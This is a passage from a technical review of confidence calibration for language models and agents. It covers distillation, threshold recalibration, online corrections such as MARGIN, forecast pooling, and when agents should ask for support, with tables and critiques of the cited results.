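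The response ends with a stated confidence, which the student also learns to imitate. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time unaided and 95% of the time when shown the solution. A confidence of 95% is then reasonable for the teacher, which sees the solution. The student will work without it and should report 60%, but the training pushes its stated confidence towards 95%.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two subjects in turn, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and tested it on the subject it had learned last. The final column is the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties.

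| Test subject and training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| Tools, after distillation | 64.7% | 99.9% | 0.352 | 0.000 |
| Tools, after corrected distillation | 66.2% | 76.8% | 0.253 | 0.510 |
| Chemistry, before training | 30.9% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| Chemistry, after distillation | 46.2% | 96.8% | 0.513 | 0.230 |
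| Chemistry, after corrected distillation | 48.6% | 43.8% | 0.126 | 0.662 |

On the tool tasks, distillation didn't change accuracy, but the model gave nearly every answer the same confidence and so lost what discrimination it had. ECE changed little because the model was already badly overconfident. On chemistry, ECE even improved, because accuracy rose more than confidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one subject only, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons, although they describe distillation as making overconfidence worse. Their term "calibration forgetting" is also too strong, since they didn't retest the first subject after the model had learned the second.

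The corrected version replaces the confidence in the training text and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The student attempts each problem eight times, a checker marks the attempts, and the student learns to state the share that succeed as its confidence. Marking the attempts requires a checker or correct solutions, which this kind of distillation already needs. Where no checker exists, agreement with the teacher's answer can be used instead. In a chemistry test, this raised ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271.

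The correction didn't carry over reliably to a subject outside the training. After corrected training on chemistry alone, the model's average confidence on tool tasks was 95% and its accuracy 65%. After corrected training on both subjects, Olmo-3-7B was underconfident on tool tasks, with 43% confidence and 68% accuracy. The measured success rates reliably correct confidence only on the kinds of problems they were measured on, so an operator who adds a new kind of task has to measure again.

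### How fast a threshold ages

How often to refit depends on how quickly the scores move. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, derive a bound for a training method that uses conformal thresholds to save computation. The model attempts each question a few times, and training stops asking for more attempts once the prediction set contains a single answer. The thresholds for those sets age as the model learns. If n is the number of training steps since the last recalibration, the expected movement of the correct threshold is at most

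C × √(ηnG² / 2β),

where η is the learning rate, G² the average squared size of the gradient, β the strength of a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, and C a constant that depends on how the scores are distributed around the threshold.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. The argument assumes that each step adds at most a fixed amount to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The probability of any event can change by at most an amount proportional to the square root of that divergence, so waiting 200 steps instead of 50 doubles the bound.

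The proof is only a sketch, and its main assumption can fail. If successive updates keep moving the model in the same direction, the divergence at first grows with the square of the number of steps, and the threshold can move in proportion to n. The penalty also ties the model to its original version, not to the version at the last recalibration, although the proof treats the two alike.

A bound on the threshold also doesn't bound coverage, because the change in coverage depends on how many right answers score near the threshold. If the correct threshold moves by 0.02, coverage changes by one point when 1% of right answers have scores in that range, but by 15 points when 15% do. The constant C is unknown in advance, so the formula can't supply a recalibration schedule.

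Experiments in one setting give a rough guide to how often to recalibrate. Fayyazi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems for 300 steps and recalibrated at different intervals. The model ended up averaging 10.4 attempts per question with recalibration every 50 steps, 13.5 with recalibration every 100 steps, and 18.2 with thresholds that never changed. Recalibrating every 25 steps doubled the calibration time, from 15 to 30 minutes, without a measurable gain in accuracy.

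These figures measure wasted attempts, not missed answers. Fayyazi and colleagues checked coverage only just after recalibrating the thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show how far coverage fell between recalibrations. An operator with 200 stored cases per task can measure this by scoring them with the updated model and counting how many right answers still meet the old threshold.

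## Correcting confidence from live outcomes

Stored cases can show how an update changed a model's scores, but measuring how often the model succeeds on a new kind of task requires outcomes from live use. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a way to use these outcomes when a coordinator gives the same task to several language models and has to choose among their answers. Each model states its confidence, but a model that states 90 may be correct less often than another that states 70. The method leaves the models unchanged and keeps a separate confidence correction for each one, which it updates as outcomes arrive.

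### How the correction works

MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each model and band it keeps two running averages, one of the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and one of the stated confidence. Each new case updates both:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new value.

With α = 0.04, the averages reflect roughly the last 25 cases in the band. The correction multiplies the stated confidence by the ratio of average accuracy to average confidence. Both averages start at the middle of the band, so the ratio starts at 1 and the correction initially has no effect.

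Suppose a model's average confidence in the top band is 0.90, but only 60% of the answers in that band are right. The ratio of accuracy to average confidence is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. Multiplying a new confidence of 0.90 by this ratio lowers it to 0.60.

A ratio based on few cases is unreliable, so MARGIN blends each band's ratio with the model's ratio over all bands. With n cases in the band, the band's ratio gets a weight of n/(n + 100). If the top band has 25 cases and the overall ratio is 0.90, the blended ratio is 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.90, or about 0.85, and the confidence of 0.90 falls only to 0.77.

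### Why failures shouldn't count for more

A designer worried about overconfidence might let failures move the accuracy average faster than successes do. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.60, and the rate is 0.04 after a success and 0.08 after a failure. If the average is currently a, a success raises it by 0.04(1 − a) and a failure lowers it by 0.08a. The two balance when

0.60 × 0.04(1 − a) = 0.40 × 0.08a,

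which gives a = 0.024/0.056, or about 0.43. More data won't remove this error of 17 points. Armstrong proves that the average settles at the true accuracy only if the two rates are equal.

The bias also appeared in practice on a set of Python problems regraded with stricter tests, where rates of 0.02 after successes and 0.08 after failures raised ECE from 2.9 to 27.4 percentage points. A designer who wants more caution can raise the gate's threshold instead, which leaves the estimate accurate.

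### From easier to harder coding tasks

In Armstrong's main test, nine models attempted 164 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and then 144 much harder ones from BigCodeBench. Each correction method received every outcome and kept what it had learned when the tasks changed. A second test moved from science questions to harder business questions, and a third used 18 models and started on BigCodeBench with no earlier outcomes. The table gives ECE in percentage points on the final set of tasks.

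| Method | Harder coding tasks | Business questions | Coding, no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.8 | 18.7 | 72.7 |
| MARGIN | 13.0 | 2.9 | 13.0 |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.3 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| Success rate by confidence level, older cases fading | 28.1 | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| Success rate by confidence level, last 200 cases | 41.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence scaled by accuracy over last 200 cases | 41.4 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
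| Accuracy over last 200 cases | 43.5 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

MARGIN was clearly better than all five alternatives after the move to harder coding tasks. On the business questions, its lead over online Platt scaling could be due to chance.

Memory length explains most of the large differences. Each model had only about 132 scored answers on the harder tasks, so HumanEval results still filled a third of a 200-case window at the end. MARGIN's bands and blending contributed almost nothing here. Its ECE was still about 13 with a single band, a version that closely resembles the method that scales confidence by recent accuracy, except that its memory is shorter. Armstrong didn't tune the alternatives, and a shorter window might have eliminated much of the difference.

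The ranking reversed when the methods started with no history. All but one of the simpler methods did better than MARGIN, and the comparison with the remaining one was inconclusive. The windowed methods had no old results to forget and used the observed success rate from the first outcome onwards. MARGIN started from the models' stated confidence, which was far too high, and moved only 4% of the way with each case.

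### Fast adaptation or low noise

With a higher learning rate, each new outcome moves the estimate further, but the influence of old tasks fades sooner. The next table shows MARGIN's ECE at different learning rates after the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench. The last column estimates how much of that error was caused by slow adaptation. The estimate assumes that the gap was still the full 66.8 points when the tasks changed and that each outcome then closed a fraction α of what was left.

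| Learning rate α | Cases needed to halve the gap | Measured ECE | ECE expected from slow adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 138 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| 0.04 | 17 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.16 | 4 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.32 | 2 | 16.3 | 1.6 |

Slow adaptation accounts for nearly all the error at rates up to 0.04, and noise is the main source at higher rates. If a model's true accuracy stays at 60%, the running average typically differs from it by 7 points at a rate of 0.04 and by 21 points at 0.32.

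The best rate depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know in advance. It was 0.08 for the move to BigCodeBench, 0.04 for a move from school to competition mathematics, and 0.02 for regrading one set of programs with stricter tests.

A change detector can avoid this choice. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) adjusts a model only when the uncertainty of its output words shifts. The adjustment moves the model's stated confidence towards its own estimate of whether the answer is true. The method needs no outcomes, but it can't correct an error that also affects that estimate.

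### Better calibration and better answers

Recalibrating one model usually preserves the order of its confidences, so it can't help in choosing among that model's answers. But correcting several models separately can change which of them ranks highest. On BigCodeBench, more confident models tended to be less accurate. When only one of two models was right, it was the more confident one just 42% of the time. MARGIN raised this to 63%.

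The coordinator adds up the corrected confidences behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Starting with no history, it raised the share of correct answers from 13.9% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench and from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. On HumanEval, the rise from 94.5% to 95.3% could be due to chance.

These gains are relative to a weak baseline. With uncorrected confidence, the leading answers tied on 60% to 79% of tasks, and a fixed order of models broke the ties. With random tie-breaking, the gain fell from 14.0 to 12.8 points on BigCodeBench but rose to 8.8 on HumanEval. Armstrong also didn't compare the vote with always using the strongest model. Two programs counted as the same answer only if their text matched almost exactly, so much of the benefit may come from learning which model to trust.

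### Combining calibrated models

The coordinator's total is not a probability, so a gate that acts on the winning answer would need its own correction. Averaging the models' confidences wouldn't remove that need, even if every model were calibrated. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors, one who reads a patient's scan and one who reads a blood test. Each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Their average is also 0.9, but someone who had seen both results would be more confident.

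How far the combined probability should rise above 0.9 depends on how much evidence the doctors share. If half of such patients are healthy and the two tests err independently, each test multiplies the odds by 9. Together they give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. If both doctors had read the same scan, the combined probability would still be 0.9.

Satopää proves that a fixed weighted average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident if the forecasts sometimes differ. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the underconfidence grows as the forecasts disagree more, so a gate using the average would ask for help too often. But averaging can improve calibration if the individual models are overconfident, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes. This may partly explain why ensembles did well on the corrupted images that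 Ovadia and colleagues tested.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (Wang, 2026) simulates five models with correlated beliefs. The share of positive cases missed rose from 2.8% to 20.3% when each model reported the forecast that was best for its own Brier score. The argument is flawed because Wang calls each model's belief calibrated but also assumes that the true probability is the average of all the beliefs, which generally makes a single belief miscalibrated. These forecasts would also average 30%, the base rate, so they can't be 37.5 points too low on average, as Wang reports. On real data about network attacks and card fraud, Wang's proposed method and simple averaging missed nearly the same share of positives. Satopää's proof is a safer basis for expecting problems when models are combined.

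### When only the chosen model gets feedback

Automatic tests can check every model's program, but many systems check only the answer they use. Armstrong repeated the coding experiment using BigCodeBench outcomes only for the model with the highest corrected confidence. ECE rose from 13.0 to 46.5 points after HumanEval and from 11.9 to 41.8 after MBPP. Models that the coordinator rarely chose kept their corrections from the easier tasks.

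Much of this rise may come from having fewer outcomes per model. If nine models shared 144 outcomes equally, each would get 16. At a rate of 0.04, slow adaptation alone would produce an ECE of about 50. Feedback on randomly chosen models might have done as badly, but Armstrong didn't test this.

Selective feedback can also make an error permanent, as when a robot underrates an action and so never tries it. Suppose the coordinator gives model A a corrected confidence of 0.70 and model B 0.50, but an update has raised B's true accuracy to 0.90. The coordinator will keep choosing A. Armstrong's tests didn't cover this case because they all moved to harder tasks or stricter marking, where old corrections tend to be too high.

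Occasional random choices can break this deadlock. If the coordinator sends a random 10% of tasks to B, it gets the 17 outcomes needed to halve the gap after about 170 tasks. B's estimate then reaches 0.70, equal to A's. If B had not improved and its accuracy were still 0.50, the random choices would lose 2 correct answers per 100 tasks.

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows how to learn from such records. A small language model sorted banking queries into categories, and the log recorded only whether each chosen category was right. The choices followed the model's own probabilities, with 10% exploration spread evenly over all categories. Training on both right and wrong choices, rather than only the right ones as many developers do, raised accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered ECE by 0.053.

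With the gate's threshold at 0.95, the model trained only on successes answered 91.6% of queries with 94.2% accuracy, while the model that also learned from failures answered 74.3% with 98.6% accuracy. Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels, so real outcomes may be less reliable. Exploration also has to reach every option, because the log contains no outcomes for untried options.

### Exploring when to ask for support

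*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies random exploration to an agent's decision to ask for support, such as advice from a person or a database query. The system learns whether support improves an answer only when the agent receives support, much as a robot may see the right answer only when it asks.

Their target is the missed-support error. Among cases where support would have improved the result, this is the share in which the agent acted alone. They prove that, for a given error, the policy that makes the fewest requests asks for support whenever the probability that support will help exceeds a threshold. This probability differs from the agent's uncertainty about its answer, as it does when the agent decides whether to retrieve more text.

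The algorithm, called SOS, works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an answer, and the system scores how likely support is to improve it.
2. If the score is at or above the threshold λ, the agent asks. Otherwise it still asks with a small probability μ.
3. If the agent asked and support helped, the system adjusts the threshold. When the score was at or above λ, it raises λ by ηα. When the score was below λ, it lowers λ by (η/μ)(1 − μ − α).

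Here α is the target error and η is the step size. With a target error of 20%, a step size of 0.01 and an exploration rate of 10%, a helpful request above the threshold raises λ by 0.002, and one below it lowers λ by 0.07. The decrease is much larger partly because dividing by μ makes up for the cases the agent doesn't see, as in ConformalDAgger.

The guarantee requires no assumption about the sequence of cases, like the worst-case results for forecasting. If support would have helped in N cases, then with probability 1 − δ the missed-support error exceeds its target by at most

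(1 + 2η/μ)/(ηN) + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(μN)) + 4 ln(4/δ)/(3μN).

The bound is loose and guarantees little early on. With 10% exploration, a step of 0.05 and 95% certainty, it allows an excess of 69 percentage points after 1,000 helpful cases, 20 points after 10,000 and 6 points after 100,000. More exploration tightens the bound but adds requests. If 70% of cases score below the threshold, exploring 10% of them adds 7 requests per 100 cases, and many of those requests are useless.

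*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system must reach a target success rate while seeing only the result and cost of the option it chose.

### How well agents ask without help

Kiyani and colleagues compared SOS with agents that decided for themselves when to ask. The table shows five of their twelve combinations of model and task. The last column was calculated for this report: an agent that asks at random in 28.4% of cases misses 71.6% of those where asking would help.

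| Agent and task | Support would help | Agent asked | Helpful cases missed | Missed by asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, diagnosis | 10.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 16.8% | 28.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34.1% | 47.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20.3% | 54.0% | 27.6% | 46.0% |

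In two of these rows, the agent's choice of when to ask for help was no better than chance. Gemini did better on mathematics, but it asked for help on about two thirds of the problems, although help would have improved only 4% of its answers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

SOS learned its score from a numerical summary of each task and adjusted the score whenever the agent got support. With the same missed-support error as the agent, SOS requested support less often in all twelve combinations. Using the agent's confidence as the score was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests than letting the agent decide when to ask.

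In this comparison, Kiyani and colleagues set each target to the agent's own error rate, which was as high as 71%, so matching it doesn't show that SOS is efficient at an error rate an operator would accept. They also used a separate stream of cases to choose the settings that gave the fewest requests, and a new deployment may not have such a stream.

### When a stricter gate improves results

A threshold works only if the score ranks cases well enough. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states the exact condition under which raising a gate's threshold never lowers the accuracy of the cases it accepts. The condition is that no confidence range has a higher success rate than all the cases above it combined. Doku calls a range that violates this condition an inversion zone.

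The altered robot log has such a zone, because the 30 grasps at 0.6 confidence succeeded more often (80%) than the 50 at 0.9 (70%). Attempting the lift in both groups gives a success rate of 74%, and a stricter gate that allows only the 0.9 group lowers it to 70%. The proof generalises this calculation. The accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy between the two thresholds and the accuracy above the higher one, so removing a range with above-average accuracy lowers the accuracy of the rest.

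The condition is easy to check on held-out data, but meeting it doesn't make a gate useful. In a test on hospital records, raising the threshold steadily improved the accuracy of predicted care pathways from 35% to 93%, but at 93% the gate accepted only 3% of cases.

Doku also tested what happens when conditions change, using film ratings and a confidence score based on the number of earlier ratings for each user and film. For new users, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For later ratings by known users, withholding the least confident tenth cut it from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035. A long history made the system confident even when the user's tastes had changed.

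Sliding-window recalibration did not fix this. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks and refitted the gate for each block on the one before it. Across the four blocks, a stricter gate increased the error at 14 steps with recalibration and 11 without. The excess came entirely from the first block, which had no earlier block to refit on. In the other three, the counts were 9 with recalibration and 10 without, so recalibration made little difference.

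Recalibration can repair an inversion only if the inversion persists from one window to the next. Histogram binning, for example, would order the robot's two groups correctly while their success rates held steady. The number of past ratings contained almost no information about whose tastes had changed, so relabelling that score could not help. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better signal. Withholding the quarter of predictions on which they disagreed most cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, and the error rose only once, slightly, as more predictions were withheld. This evidence of failure under drift comes from a single dataset.
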